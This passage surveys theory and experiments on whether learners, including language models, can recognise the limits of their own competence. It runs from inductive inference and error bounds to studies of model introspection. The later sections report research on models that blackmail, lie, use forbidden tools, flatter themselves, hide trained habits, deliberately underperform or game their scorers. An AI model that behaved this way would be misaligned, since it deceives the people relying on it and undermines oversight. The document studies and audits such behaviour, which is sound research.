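Jain and colleagues use this difficulty to prove that no learner can learn the whole class and also refuse every other function infinitely often. Suppose a learner could. By the recursion theorem, there is a program e that can use its own code number. It outputs e zeros and then a 1. It then searches for a continuation, made of 0s and 1s, on which the learner refuses, outputs that continuation, and repeats the search. If every search succeeds, e computes a function in the class, but the learner refuses it infinitely often and so fails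 to learn it. If some search fails, the output so far is a record after which the learner never refuses, whatever 0s and 1s follow. The learner would then have to learn every computable continuation of that record made of 0s and 1s, which is impossible for the same reason that no learner can learn every computable function.

A time limit removes the difficulty. In another of their examples, the first value of a function is the code number of a program that computes it, and each later value is at least the number of steps the program needs to compute the value before. The learner guesses this program and runs it. If the program takes more steps than the next value allows, or gives a wrong value, the learner refuses for good. This learner can recognise its failures because the data limit the length of each computation, so it can check each value in a finite time.

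### Learners that judge the data so far

*Reflecting and Self-Confident Inductive Inference Machines* (Jantke, 1995) studies learners that judge whether the information they have received exceeds their abilities. A learner is *self-confident* if it normally trusts its ability to solve the problem it is given, and *reflecting* if it also recognises problems that exceed its competence. The main result is that, roughly speaking, such a learner exists for a class of problems only if the class can be extended so that reflection becomes unnecessary.

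The functions that switch from 0 to 1 show how such an extension works. After 0, 0, 1, 0, the learner could refuse, or it could guess that the record continues with zeros forever. If it makes this guess whenever a record breaks the pattern, it still learns all the original functions, and it also learns every function that breaks the pattern and later ends in zeros. Every finite record then fits some function it can learn, so it can truthfully report "this is within my abilities" at every step without checking anything.

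The same construction works for other reflecting learners. The extended learner guesses zeros whenever the original would report that a record is beyond it. On the functions the original could learn, such reports eventually stop, so the extended learner can still learn them. Jantke also found, to his surprise, that learners that judge their competence immediately are as powerful as learners that may take an unknown amount of time. The construction makes this less surprising, since the extended learner has nothing to judge.

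This kind of competence is much weaker than it sounds, because a record can fit a function the learner can learn even when it comes from one the learner can't. For example, we can extend the class in which the first 1 gives the number of a program by adding every function that consists of a finite record, then a 2, then zeros forever. The learner guesses program i, where i is the number given by the first 1, until a value other than 0 or 1 appears. After that, it guesses that the remaining values are zeros. It learns the whole extended class, and every finite record fits some function in that class, so it never has to report a failure. Yet if program i gets stuck and the data continue with 0s and 1s, the learner keeps its wrong guess forever, while correctly reporting at each step that the data so far fit a function it can learn.

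Jain and colleagues point out that learners of Jantke's type can learn richer classes than learners that must refuse everything they can't learn, but that for some of those classes every learner of Jantke's type settles on wrong hypotheses for infinitely many functions. The class just described is one of them. If a learner for it went wrong on only finitely many functions, a designer could make it reliable by giving it a list of those functions and their programs, but the earlier proof shows that no learner for this class can be reliable.

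Gunter Grieser continued this line of work, beginning with *Reflecting Inductive Inference Machines and Its Improvement by Therapy* (1996). *Reflective inductive inference of recursive functions* (2008) distinguishes four types of reflection: in the limit, optimistic, pessimistic and exact. Grieser compares their power with that of ordinary learning in the limit, learning in which each guess must agree with the data so far, and learning in which the learner must announce its final guess.

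### Flexible learners and real data

The learners in these theorems receive exact values, forget nothing and have unlimited time. With real data, a single miscopied value would make even the learner for functions that switch from 0 to 1 refuse a function it could have learned. It could wait for several contradictions before refusing, but then it would have to assume something about how often errors occur.

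The theorems are most relevant to learners that can fit almost any data, such as large enough neural networks. Such a learner is in much the same position as the one that always guesses zeros. No training set contradicts all its hypotheses, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the problem is within its range. A less flexible learner is more likely to notice a failure. For example, if a learner considers only straight lines and is given exact data from a curve, it will find three points that no line fits.

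A flexible learner can still keep track of how often new data force it to change its guess. Suppose one learner has seen 10,000 values and last changed its guess at the 40th, while another still changes its guess at every third value. We can reasonably be more confident in the first. Tests on data held back from training allow a similar comparison. The theorems allow this kind of judgement but show that it can't come with a guarantee that covers every computable function.

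A learner with a prior could go further and say that a problem is probably beyond it. But that probability would depend on the prior, and Dawid's forecaster, who had to be certain that he was well calibrated, shows that a prior can be a very poor guide to its own fit. Failing to learn a function exactly may also matter little. If a function is 1 at every thousandth position and 0 elsewhere, the learner that guesses zeros will refuse it infinitely often, even though it predicts the next value correctly 99.9% of the time.

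Knowledge about the source of the data can make a final refusal possible where the theorems otherwise rule it out. Suppose a designer knows that every function the learner will meet is either 0 from position 1,000 onwards or has a non-zero value in every stretch of 100 positions. The learner can then wait until position 1,000 and check the next 100 values. If they are all 0, it can announce success. Otherwise, it can refuse for good. But the learner cannot check that the designer is right about the functions it will meet. If some function has its last non-zero value at position 1,500, the learner may wrongly announce success, or refuse a function that it would have learned by continuing to guess zeros.

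## What tests and outside checkers can establish

A learner can't prove from its own code that its inductive bias suits the world, but it can collect evidence by testing its predictions on cases it has never seen. It can also let someone else check its results.

### A test on fresh cases

Suppose a trained learner has an unknown error rate p on some source of cases. We draw m new cases independently from that source and count the errors. The observed error rate will rarely be p exactly, but we can limit how often it is off by some margin ε or more:

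1. Let X be the number of errors minus its expected value, mp. If the observed rate is too high by at least ε, then X is at least mε, so for any t > 0 the quantity e^(tX) is at least e^(tmε). Since e^(tX) is never negative, the probability of this is at most the average of e^(tX) divided by e^(tmε).
2. The cases are independent, so the average of e^(tX) is a product of m factors, one for each case. Wassily Hoeffding showed in 1963 that each factor is at most e^(t²/8).
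3. The probability is therefore at most e^(mt²/8 − tmε). This is smallest when t = 4ε, which gives e^(−2mε²).
4. The same argument covers rates that are too low, so the chance of an error of ε or more in either direction is at most 2e^(−2mε²).

With 10,000 test cases, the margin of error at 99% confidence is √(ln 200 / 20,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. If the learner gets 500 cases wrong, we can be 99% confident that its true error rate is between 3.4% and 6.6%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

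The formula doesn't include the learner's size or prior, so the margin of error is the same for a one-line rule and a network with billions of parameters. But the test can miss rare failures. A learner that fails once in about 2,200 cases has a 1% chance of a perfect score on 10,000 test cases.

The calculation also assumes that the test cases did not influence the choice of learner. If a developer tries 1,000 finished learners on the same 10,000 cases and keeps the best, the margin that covers all of them grows to 2.5 percentage points. With fewer cases, choosing this way can make the test useless. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (Feldman, Kale and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that amounts to testing 1,025 predictors on ten yes-or-no questions. One predictor is always right and the rest guess by tossing a coin. There is a 37% chance that exactly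 one of the coin-tossers also gets all ten right. The test results then can't distinguish the two, so whichever we choose is equally likely to have a true accuracy of 100% or 50%.

The most important condition is that future cases come from the same source as the test cases. If 10% of them come from elsewhere, a learner with a 5% error rate on the original source could be wrong up to 14.5% of the time. A held-out test therefore supports a claim about fit to one source, and we face Hume's problem again when we ask whether future cases will come from that source.

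### Estimating the error from the training data

Fresh labelled cases can be expensive, and a test score doesn't show why a learner succeeds. So theorists have looked for *generalisation bounds*, which are upper limits on a learner's error on new cases, calculated only from its training data and facts about the learner.

The classic generalization bounds depend on the VC dimension of the learner's set of hypotheses. If this dimension is finite and the sample is large enough, then very probably every hypothesis in the set has a training error close to its true error (Sterkenburg, 2024, *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*). The necessary sample size grows with the VC dimension, and large networks are usually trained on far too few examples for such a bound to be informative.

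PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, use the learner's prior instead. The learner fixes a prior P over hypotheses before it sees any data. Training gives it a new distribution Q, from which it draws a hypothesis at random for each prediction. In a standard version, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new cases ≤ training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / 2m).

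Here KL(Q‖P) measures how far training has moved the learner from its prior. If the learner ends up with a single hypothesis that had prior weight w, KL(Q‖P) equals ln(1/w). With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the allowance added to the training error is about 2 percentage points if training changed nothing, 22 points if KL(Q‖P) is 1,000, and 50 points if it is 5,000. For a yes-or-no question, an allowance of 50 points guarantees nothing better than guessing.

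A learner that knows its prior can compute this bound itself. As long as the examples are independent draws from one source, the bound holds even if the prior is bad, though a bad prior makes it large.

For neural networks, most known bounds of either kind are far above the true error. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved that no bound can be close to the true error for every learner and every source in an overparameterised setting. They define such a setting as one with too few examples for any learner to succeed on all the sources under consideration.

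For example, suppose there are 1,000 pictures and a learner has seen the labels of 500. In one case, the learner happens to favour the correct labelling of all 1,000, so its error rate is 0. In another, a different learner sees the same 500 labels and returns the same labelling, but the true labels of the other 500 pictures are unrelated to it. This learner gets about half of those wrong, so its error rate over all 1,000 is about 1/4. A bound that uses only the training data and the returned labelling must give the same number in both cases, so it is off by at least about 1/8 in one of them.

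Access to the learner's code would distinguish these two learners, but code doesn't always show how accurate a learner will be. For example, a learner might use only rules that add up some of the bits in a three-bit string and answer 1 if the total is odd, and prefer rules that ignore the third bit. If the training examples are 100 → 1 and 010 → 0, the only rules that fit are one that uses the first bit alone and one that adds the first and third bits. The learner picks the first rule. Its code and data are the same whichever rule is true, but it makes no errors if the first is true and is wrong on half of all strings if the second is.

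Gastpar and his co-authors prove that, for longer strings and a family of learners with this type of bias, any error estimate can be off by at least 0.25 with a probability of about a third. They conclude that "an algorithm cannot perform well and be certain of it when it does."

That conclusion is too broad if stated without its assumptions. As in the no-free-lunch theorems, the difficulty comes from counting sources that a user may have good reason to exclude, such as pictures whose labels have nothing to do with their content. The theorems don't show that a particular bound is loose for a particular network, and the paper acknowledges that researchers disagree about how far its results apply to published bounds. It recommends that anyone who proposes a bound state which sources or learning algorithms it is meant for.

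Some learners do allow accurate estimates of their error. *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that a tight bound exists if a learner is stable enough, meaning that removing a block of examples hardly changes its error. One can then train the learner without the block, test it on the block, and use the result to estimate the error of the learner trained on all the examples. Certain inductive biases make a learner unstable and rule out any tight bound.

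Feldman and his co-authors found another favourable case, a simple rule combined with a memorised list of exceptions. The training error of such a learner is always zero, so it can't be used to estimate the error on new examples. The learner can fail only on examples that it hasn't seen and that the simple rule gets wrong. The estimated error rate is the fraction of training examples that the rule got wrong and that occurred exactly once, so 300 among 10,000 gives 3%. The estimate is reliable if the rule comes from a set with a low VC dimension compared with the number of training examples.

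### Testing an assumption before relying on it

Some guarantees hold only for certain kinds of input. For example, some algorithms learn *halfspaces*, which are rules that multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and answer yes if the total is above a cutoff. These algorithms can find a nearly optimal halfspace, even with unreliable labels, if the features follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in every direction). But a learner can't confirm that its inputs are Gaussian. If someone drew an enormous list of points from a Gaussian and then picked inputs at random from that list, a sample would look Gaussian until points began to repeat.

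Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, proposed testing only for what the learner's guarantee needs. Their *testable learning* pairs a learner with a tester. *Efficient Testable Learning of Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (2023) states that the learner's output must be trustworthy whenever the tester accepts, and that the tester must rarely reject data that satisfy the assumption. For halfspaces, testers can compare averages in the data with those of a standard Gaussian, where the average of x² is 1, the average of x⁴ is 3, and products of different features also have known averages. Inputs from the enormous list would pass, which is harmless because the learner's guarantee holds for them too.

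The extra test can add little to the running time or increase it enormously. For halfspaces, *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) reports a running time of roughly n to the power 1/ε², where ε is the permitted excess error, about the same as for ordinary learning. For some other problems, Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that learning takes about 2 to the power √n steps, while any tester and learner together need about 2 to the power n. For n = 100, ignoring constants, learning alone takes about a thousand steps, and testing and learning together take about 10³⁰.

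Of these methods, testable learning comes closest to a learner that checks its own bias. It can refuse after a finite sample, which many learners in Jain and colleagues' theory could never safely do. But its guarantee still depends on the examples being independent draws from one source. Acceptance also shows only that the learner's error rate is close to that of the best halfspace, which may still be high.

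### Learners that change their own bias

All these guarantees apply to a learner whose way of learning stays the same. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, study agents that rewrite themselves whenever they can prove that a change would immediately raise their score. If the score rewards a closer fit to the current data and a richer set of hypotheses, such an agent may keep enlarging its set of hypotheses forever. It may then lose any guarantee about new cases, even though it proved that each change would raise its score.

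Their main theorem is that an agent keeps a guarantee that holds for any data source if and only if there is a single finite limit on the VC dimension of every set of hypotheses it could reach by modifying itself. If that limit is K, a sample large enough for dimension K is large enough at every stage, but if the dimension can grow without limit, no sample size is enough for all stages. The theorem assumes independent examples from one unchanging source, separate training and validation data, and changes to one aspect of the agent at a time. It covers the number of examples the agent needs, not computing time.

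Wang and colleagues propose that an agent accept a change only if the new version stays within a preset capacity limit and its validation error falls by more than 2ε + τ. ε covers the uncertainty in the validation scores, and τ is the smallest real improvement worth having. Each accepted change then very probably lowers the true error by at least τ. If the error starts at 30% and can't fall below 10%, a τ of 1 percentage point allows at most 20 changes. In one of their experiments, an agent with this rule finished with a test loss of 0.350, compared with 0.409 for an agent that kept expanding.

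The rule is very cautious because it lets the agent reuse the same validation data for every change. With a VC dimension of up to 100 and 10,000 validation cases, ε is around 10 percentage points, ignoring constants, so a change would have to reduce the error by more than 20 points. An agent that could draw 10,000 fresh cases for each change would need no capacity limit to compare two versions. By Hoeffding's bound, a measured improvement of 3.5 points would show with 99% confidence that the new version is better. An agent without a capacity limit may still perform well, but it loses a guarantee that covers every possible source. Most large neural networks never had a useful guarantee of that kind.

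### A weak verifier and a strong learner

A buyer who lacks the data or computing power to train a model may still want to check one. In *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, Shafer (2026) imagines a seller who asks a million dollars for a model with 80% accuracy. The buyer can confirm the 80% with a held-out test. Finding out whether 80% is good is harder, because that depends on how well the best available rule would do.

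*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) describes protocols in which the buyer of a model questions the seller. An honest seller must be able to convince the buyer with high probability, while a dishonest seller, even with unlimited computing power, must have only a small chance of getting a bad model accepted.

Their simplest protocol is for rules with a single cutoff. Suppose a bank wants to predict from a credit score between 0 and 1 whether a borrower will repay. Each rule predicts "no" below some cutoff and "yes" at or above it.

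1. The seller sends the rule with cutoff 0.5 and claims that its error rate is 20%.
2. To show that other cutoffs aren't much better, the seller also sends two scores, 0.4 and 0.6. The seller claims that 9% of all cases are borrowers who scored below 0.4 and repaid, and another 9% are borrowers who scored 0.6 or more and defaulted.
3. The bank draws fresh cases of its own and estimates the rule's error rate and the size of each group.
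4. The bank accepts if all three estimates are close to the seller's figures, and rejects otherwise.

A cutoff of 0.4 or less gets the whole second group wrong, and a higher cutoff gets the whole first group wrong. No cutoff can have an error rate below 9%, so the seller's rule makes at most slightly more than twice as many errors as the best one. The bank doesn't have to trust the seller, because it measures the groups itself. With 10,000 cases, it can be 99% confident that all three estimates are within 1.8 percentage points of the truth. The factor of two is a weakness of the method, which in general can guarantee a lower bound of only half the best rule's error.

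For a single cutoff, the bank would need about as much data to check the seller's rule as to find a good one itself. Checking takes less data than learning when rules have many cutoffs, one for each of d separate ranges. The seller then sends d pairs of scores, and the bank tests whether cases are spread over all the groups as the seller claims. It can do this without measuring each group, partly by counting how often two cases fall into the same one. Such coincidences start to appear after about √d cases, and Goldwasser and her co-authors show that roughly this many are enough for checking, while learning takes about d. With a million cutoffs, and ignoring constants, the bank needs about a thousand cases instead of a million.

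A seller can't always help this much. Shafer reports that for any set of rules with VC dimension d, the buyer needs at least about √d cases if the protocol has to work for every source. Goldwasser and her co-authors show that for some sets, verification takes nearly as much data as learning.

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how the buyer can also check a model's score without grading most of the test cases. Checking the score to within about 1 percentage point still takes on the order of 10,000 fresh cases, and the paper proves that no protocol can generally avoid this. But the model's owner can grade them all. The buyer checks that the grades average to the claimed score, then regrades about 300 cases chosen at random. If the owner's average is off by a full point, at least 1% of the grades must be false, and the regrading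 has a 95% chance of finding one. This is valuable when grading requires a doctor or a lawyer. The method requires the two sides to grade alike, although the paper has a version that tolerates limited disagreement.

### Models that prove single answers

An average error rate doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is correct. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train models to give each answer with a proof that a fixed program can check. For any question, the program must have at most a small chance of accepting a wrong answer, whichever model produced the proof. The trained model only has to succeed on most questions.

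Their experiment used the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. Suppose a model answers 53 for 212 and 159. To prove it, the model can give the equations 212 = 4 × 53, 159 = 3 × 53, and 212 − 159 = 53. The first two show that 53 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both must also divide their difference, 53, so no common divisor is greater than 53. The verifier can check this with a little arithmetic, without any information about the model's training or bias.

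A self-proving model depends on a verifier that is right about every question. Arithmetic and formal mathematics have such verifiers, but a forecast of tomorrow's rain has no proof that a program could check today. The model therefore avoids the problem of induction only on questions that don't require induction.

### Who checks the checker

An outsider with stronger axioms can avoid the Löbian obstacle, just as an agent can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker theory. For example, an engineer who reasons in ZFC can approve an agent that acts on proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), but she has to take ZFC itself on trust. The agent would have to accept that what ZFC proves is true to conclude from her approval that its own proofs are reliable, and that is a stronger assumption than the one it wanted to justify.

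Stronger axioms don't help with undecidability, because Rice's theorem applies to any all-purpose checker. Practical checkers avoid this problem by establishing less. The bank in the cutoff example estimates an error rate on one source, without needing to know what the seller's program would do with every input. A self-proving model's verifier can reject a correct answer that comes without a proof.

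It is also not enough to verify that a learner ran the right program. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) describes protocols for checking long computations in which the verifier's running time grows little faster than the length of the input. But Goldwasser and colleagues point out that checking a program's execution can't detect poor training data, and that even a correctly executed algorithm may produce a bad model.

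A learner could run many of these tests on itself. Hoeffding's bound is the same no matter who draws the test cases, as long as the cases had no influence on training. But users who rely on a self-test must trust the learner's account of where the cases came from, while an outside checker can draw new ones.

The outsider's judgement then becomes the weak point. The theorems assume the verifier carries out every check correctly, which is reasonable for arithmetic but less so when the verifier is a person or another language model. *Trust but Verify* (2026) warns that a language model near the limit of its competence may reject sound arguments and accept flawed ones. Anyone using a language model as the verifier would need to test it too, on cases whose answers they already know.

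## Whether language models can report what training has taught them

Testing a learner takes time, and a tester can try only a small fraction of the situations the learner will meet. A language model is a network trained to predict text and then usually trained further to answer questions, so we can save time by asking it how it would behave. If its answers were reliable, they would at least partly describe a bias that nobody wrote down.

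A correct answer doesn't show self-knowledge, though. A model that reports giving in when users disagree with it may be right only because most chatbots do this and its training text discusses them at length. Researchers therefore look for *privileged access*, which is knowledge a model has of itself that an outsider with the same evidence lacks.

### Predicting one's own next answer

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) had two models predict the same behaviour. A typical question gives a model the start of a sentence and asks what the second character of its continuation would be. The researchers check the prediction by giving the model the same sentence in a separate conversation. Because the question asks for a property of the continuation, the model can't succeed by simply completing the sentence. It must also answer without writing out any reasoning.

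At first the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. After each model was fine-tuned on 30,000 facts about its own behaviour, GPT-4o's accuracy on unfamiliar sets of prompts rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. Models trained on the same kind of facts about another model predicted it less accurately than it predicted itself. Llama 70B predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama with only 31.8%. Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples, so more data didn't close the gap.

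In another experiment, the team took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and trained it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This also changed how it answered other prompts. On those prompts, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although nobody had trained it to predict the new behaviour.

Binder and his co-authors suggest that the models simulate themselves. Given "Near the summits of Mount", the network's earlier layers might arrive at "Fuji", and its later layers might then select the second letter, "u". This resembles a program that runs its own prediction rule on one record. The models could not predict the sentiment of a review they would write or the name of a story's main character. Self-simulation would explain such failures, since a network does too little computation before each word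 to compose a film review. The models also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether they would abandon an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%. The team concedes that the successful tasks have no practical use, because anyone can run the model and see its output.

### Describing a learned habit

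In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues asked language models about their habits instead of single answers. They fine-tuned models to have particular habits, such as writing insecure code, and found that the models could then describe these habits, even though the training examples had only demonstrated them. One such description was "The code I write is insecure". Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) describe the experiment's design in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*.

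Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tracked such descriptions through two rounds of training. Fine-tuning a model on wrong answers to trivia questions can make it toxic in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. The researchers induced this effect in GPT-4.1 models and then reversed it. The misaligned models rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original and realigned models rated themselves.

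These self-descriptions were accurate, but an outsider who read Betley's training examples could have given the same ones. Song and her co-authors add that ordinary training text may already link unsafe code with statements about writing it, so a model that learns one may produce the other. The harmfulness ratings could have a similar explanation, since training that makes a model talk like a villain may also make it describe itself as one without examining its own behaviour.

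### Comparing a model with its near-twins

Song and colleagues also doubted that Binder's comparison isolated self-knowledge. GPT-4o and Llama differ in their training data and inductive biases, so Llama might have predicted its own behavior better than GPT-4o did simply because GPT-4o is less similar to Llama. A fairer comparison would use a more similar model, such as one with the same design and training data but different random starting weights.

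They tested 21 open models, with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, on pairs of sentences in which only one sentence was grammatical. A model's direct preference for sentence S₁ over S₂ is log P(S₁) − log P(S₂), where P is the probability the model assigns to a sentence. Its stated preference is how strongly it favours S₁ when asked which sentence is better English. If a model has privileged access, its stated preferences should match its own direct preferences better than they match those of a very similar model.

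The correlation between stated and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model. A model's stated preferences predicted its own direct preferences no better than we would expect from the model's similarity to itself. The result was the same when the models chose between two possible next words, including in random sequences of words where no answer was correct.

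This weakens Binder's conclusion without refuting it, because Song's team gave its models no training in self-prediction, which Binder's models needed to do well. The earlier results still apply to a user who has no near-twin to consult. But a user who can run the model does better still, and Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, mention a proposed standard that takes this into account. It counts a self-report as introspection only if the report is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same or less computation.

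Song and her co-authors accept that larger, closed models might behave differently. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models do have privileged access to how they answer, based on a benchmark designed to rule out inferences an outside observer could make. The models' success didn't carry over easily between models or tasks.

### Nine tests of behaviour

The most thorough test of what models say about their own dispositions is *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), published in September. It covers nine evaluations, which measure:

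- demographic bias in decisions such as loans
- factual knowledge
- giving in to a user who wrongly objects to a correct answer
- choosing a wrong exam answer because it earns more points
- using forbidden tools under pressure
- lying under pressure
- harmful acts such as blackmail by an AI agent whose goals are under threat
- breaking company policy at a simulated airline service desk
- handing the airline's customer over to a human

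Six of the twelve model entries were small or medium models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with its reasoning mode on and off.

Each evaluation has several conditions. In the test of whether the model gives in to users, each condition is an exam subject, and the measured rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer in that subject. The model predicts its rate for every condition, and the score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates. A score of 1 would mean the two rates rise and fall exactly together. A model that predicts the same rate for every condition scores 0.

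Blandfort and Pawar varied what the predictor knew and whom the question was about. The scores are averages over models and evaluations:

| Evidence given | Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model, about itself | +0.19 |
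| The model's measured rates in other conditions | An outside model, Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.28 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | +0.24 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Average of other models' answers about themselves | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | Average, without asking any model | +0.53 |

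Seeing the exact questions clearly helped, but asking the model about itself (+0.24) showed no advantage over asking a general question (+0.28). The difference is small enough to be chance, so we can't conclude that the general question is better. The models' answers also fitted other models' behaviour (a correlation of +0.25) almost as well as their own (+0.27).

One possible explanation is that the models behave so similarly that there is little individual behaviour to know about. To check this, Blandfort and Pawar estimated the share of reliable variation in each model's rates that the other models' behaviour doesn't explain. It was about 4% for factual knowledge but about 97% for breaking airline policy. Even for airline policy, the models' predictions about themselves had a correlation of only +0.11 when they saw the test material. This evidence is limited, though, because the correlation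 is based on seven conditions and the models saw only the opening of each long interaction.

The study did find a small sign that models have information specific to themselves. After removing what the other models' behaviour predicts, a model's answers based on the exact questions still had a correlation of +0.12 with its own rates. This could come from self-knowledge or from reading the questions in a way the other models didn't. A follow-up test on factual knowledge suggests a mixture of the two. When a model predicted how a different, named model would score, its predictions fitted its own scores (+0.28) better than the named model's (+0.21). Apparently, a model works out part of the answer when it reads a question, so its own ability affects its forecast for any model. The forecast therefore contains real information about the model making it, but the model doesn't use it as information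 about itself.

Larger models were no better at this. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the leading models' plain self-reports scored 0.02 higher than the smaller models', with a margin of error of about 0.15. Reasoning helped some models predict their own behaviour, but it helped them about as much in predicting the behaviour of AI in general.

### Why the answers flatter

Models consistently rated themselves more favorably than they rated a generic agent. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they estimated their own rates to be 15 percentage points lower than the generic agent's, or 9 points lower when they could see the exact questions. On factual knowledge, where a high rate is good, they estimated their own rates to be higher.

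Blandfort and Pawar traced part of this to how models interpret the question. A model asked how often it would give in to a user tends to state a policy, "I would not", and answer zero, but it estimates a frequency when asked about a typical assistant. In one comparison, 72% of models' answers about themselves were exactly zero, compared with 49% of their answers about AI in general.

We can't correct the bias by adding 15 points to every answer, because the two questions also rank the conditions differently. The models don't seem to be concealing true rates that they know. The researchers tried a survey technique in which a model reports only how many behaviours on a list it would show, so it never has to admit to a specific one. The answers implied by these counts did not correlate with the model's behaviour. Still, the experiments can't fully distinguish ignorance from deliberate concealment.

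### Training a model on its own record

If models lack this knowledge, training might provide it. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own answers to yes-or-no questions about behaviour. Sometimes "yes" affirms the behaviour and sometimes "no" does, so the records show how strongly the wording biases a model towards "yes". This bias differs between models, so predicting it is a good test of individual self-knowledge. All four models predicted their own bias better after training.

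A model's answers about itself come from the same weights as the rest of its behaviour, so training it to describe its behaviour can also change that behaviour. Suppose a model says "yes" to 60% of some kind of question, and we train it to report 60%. If the training also raises its actual rate to 70%, the report is now wrong. We can measure again and train it to report 70%, but that may change the rate again. The procedure succeeds only if it reaches a fixed point, where learning the correct description no longer changes the behaviour. The same problem arises when an agent reacts to a forecast about itself, although in the model's case the change is a side effect of training.

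Gemma's behaviour barely changed, and after one round its predictions had a correlation of about 0.95 with both its old and its new behaviour. Qwen's predictions correlated better with its old behaviour (0.95) than with its new behaviour (0.85), so it was still partly describing its old behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar say the same of Llama, whose behaviour changed most, but their figures show that its predictions correlated better with its new behaviour (0.93) than with its old behaviour (0.74).

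The training also taught the models less than the improved predictions on the demographic bias test suggest, because part of the gain came from the models becoming more typical and so easier for anyone to predict. For Gemma, the correlation rose by 0.41, while a forecast based only on other models' behaviour improved by 0.12.

They also repeated Binder's type of training with 30,000 examples. Llama's accuracy in predicting single answers rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, which confirms that models can learn this skill. But the correlation between its self-reported rates and its behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. They tentatively suggest that a network already computes something about its answer when it reads a prompt, so training only has to connect this to a report, whereas no single computation contains its rate over hundreds of situations.

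### Adapters that draw out a description

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, had more success by training models to report many different habits. They made hundreds of fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known habit, such as adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained one adapter, a small set of additional weights that can be attached to any of the copies to make it describe its habit. They used a further round of training to favour accurate descriptions over invented ones.

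They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden habits and were trained not to confess them. An AI investigator could question each model, use one additional tool and make ten guesses. It found the habit 59% of the time with the adapter, 53% with the best competing tool, and 44% with the best tool that examines a model's internals. An outsider could therefore have discovered most of these habits without a self-report.

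The adapter produced a more impressive result with nine models trained to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. Someone inspecting the training data might have seen only harmless or unreadable text, and the models behaved normally in plain language. With the adapter, 58% of attempts gave a correct description, and seven of the nine models gave at least one, although no description mentioned the cipher. These reports contained information from the weights that would have been very hard to get by reading the data or chatting with the models.

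False reports remain common. For two models that deliberately underperform, 33% of the adapter's answers mentioned this habit, but so did 16% of its answers about models with other hidden habits. If one model in ten underperforms deliberately, a single such answer raises the probability that a given model does so from 10% to only about 19%. Another model had learned dozens of ways to exploit the system that scored its answers. The adapter revealed 16 of that model's 52 habits, compared with 2 without it, but never the aim that connected them.

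The adapter is also better at reporting recent changes than long-standing traits. In a test of two habits, it described them in 22% and 26% of its answers when they came from later fine-tuning, but in only 8% and 10% when the model already had them during the adapter's training. This difference is relevant to inductive bias because a language model presumably acquires much of it before any fine-tuning.

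### Accurate reports that arrive late

Self-reports can also become accurate without any training in self-description. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained models to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters. One character might be choosing between washing machines that differ in five respects, including noise and price. Each character has hidden weights p₁, …, p₅ and prefers the machine with the higher total

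p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p₅x₅,

where each xᵢ is a feature rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The weights are random, so common sense about washing machines doesn't reveal them. The model sees only choices during training. Afterwards, the researchers estimate the weights it is using from its new choices and ask it, in a separate conversation, to state them.

Early in training, a 32-billion-parameter model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but the weights it stated had a correlation of only 0.25 with those it was using. Later these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, so the model learned to choose well long before it could describe how it was choosing. Smaller models from the same family learned to choose nearly as well but never learned to describe their choices, and two of them described their preferences worse than chance. The researchers recovered the weights from the choices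 with ordinary statistics, so an outsider could have known them too.

The more original result is a possible way to recognise a trustworthy report. Atkinson and his co-authors compared 32 pairs of models that chose about equally well, but only one model in each pair reported accurately. They measured how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to a model's choices and to its reports. The two patterns of contributions had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. If this holds outside such a narrow setting, an auditor could judge whether a report draws on the same source as the behaviour without already knowing the right answer.

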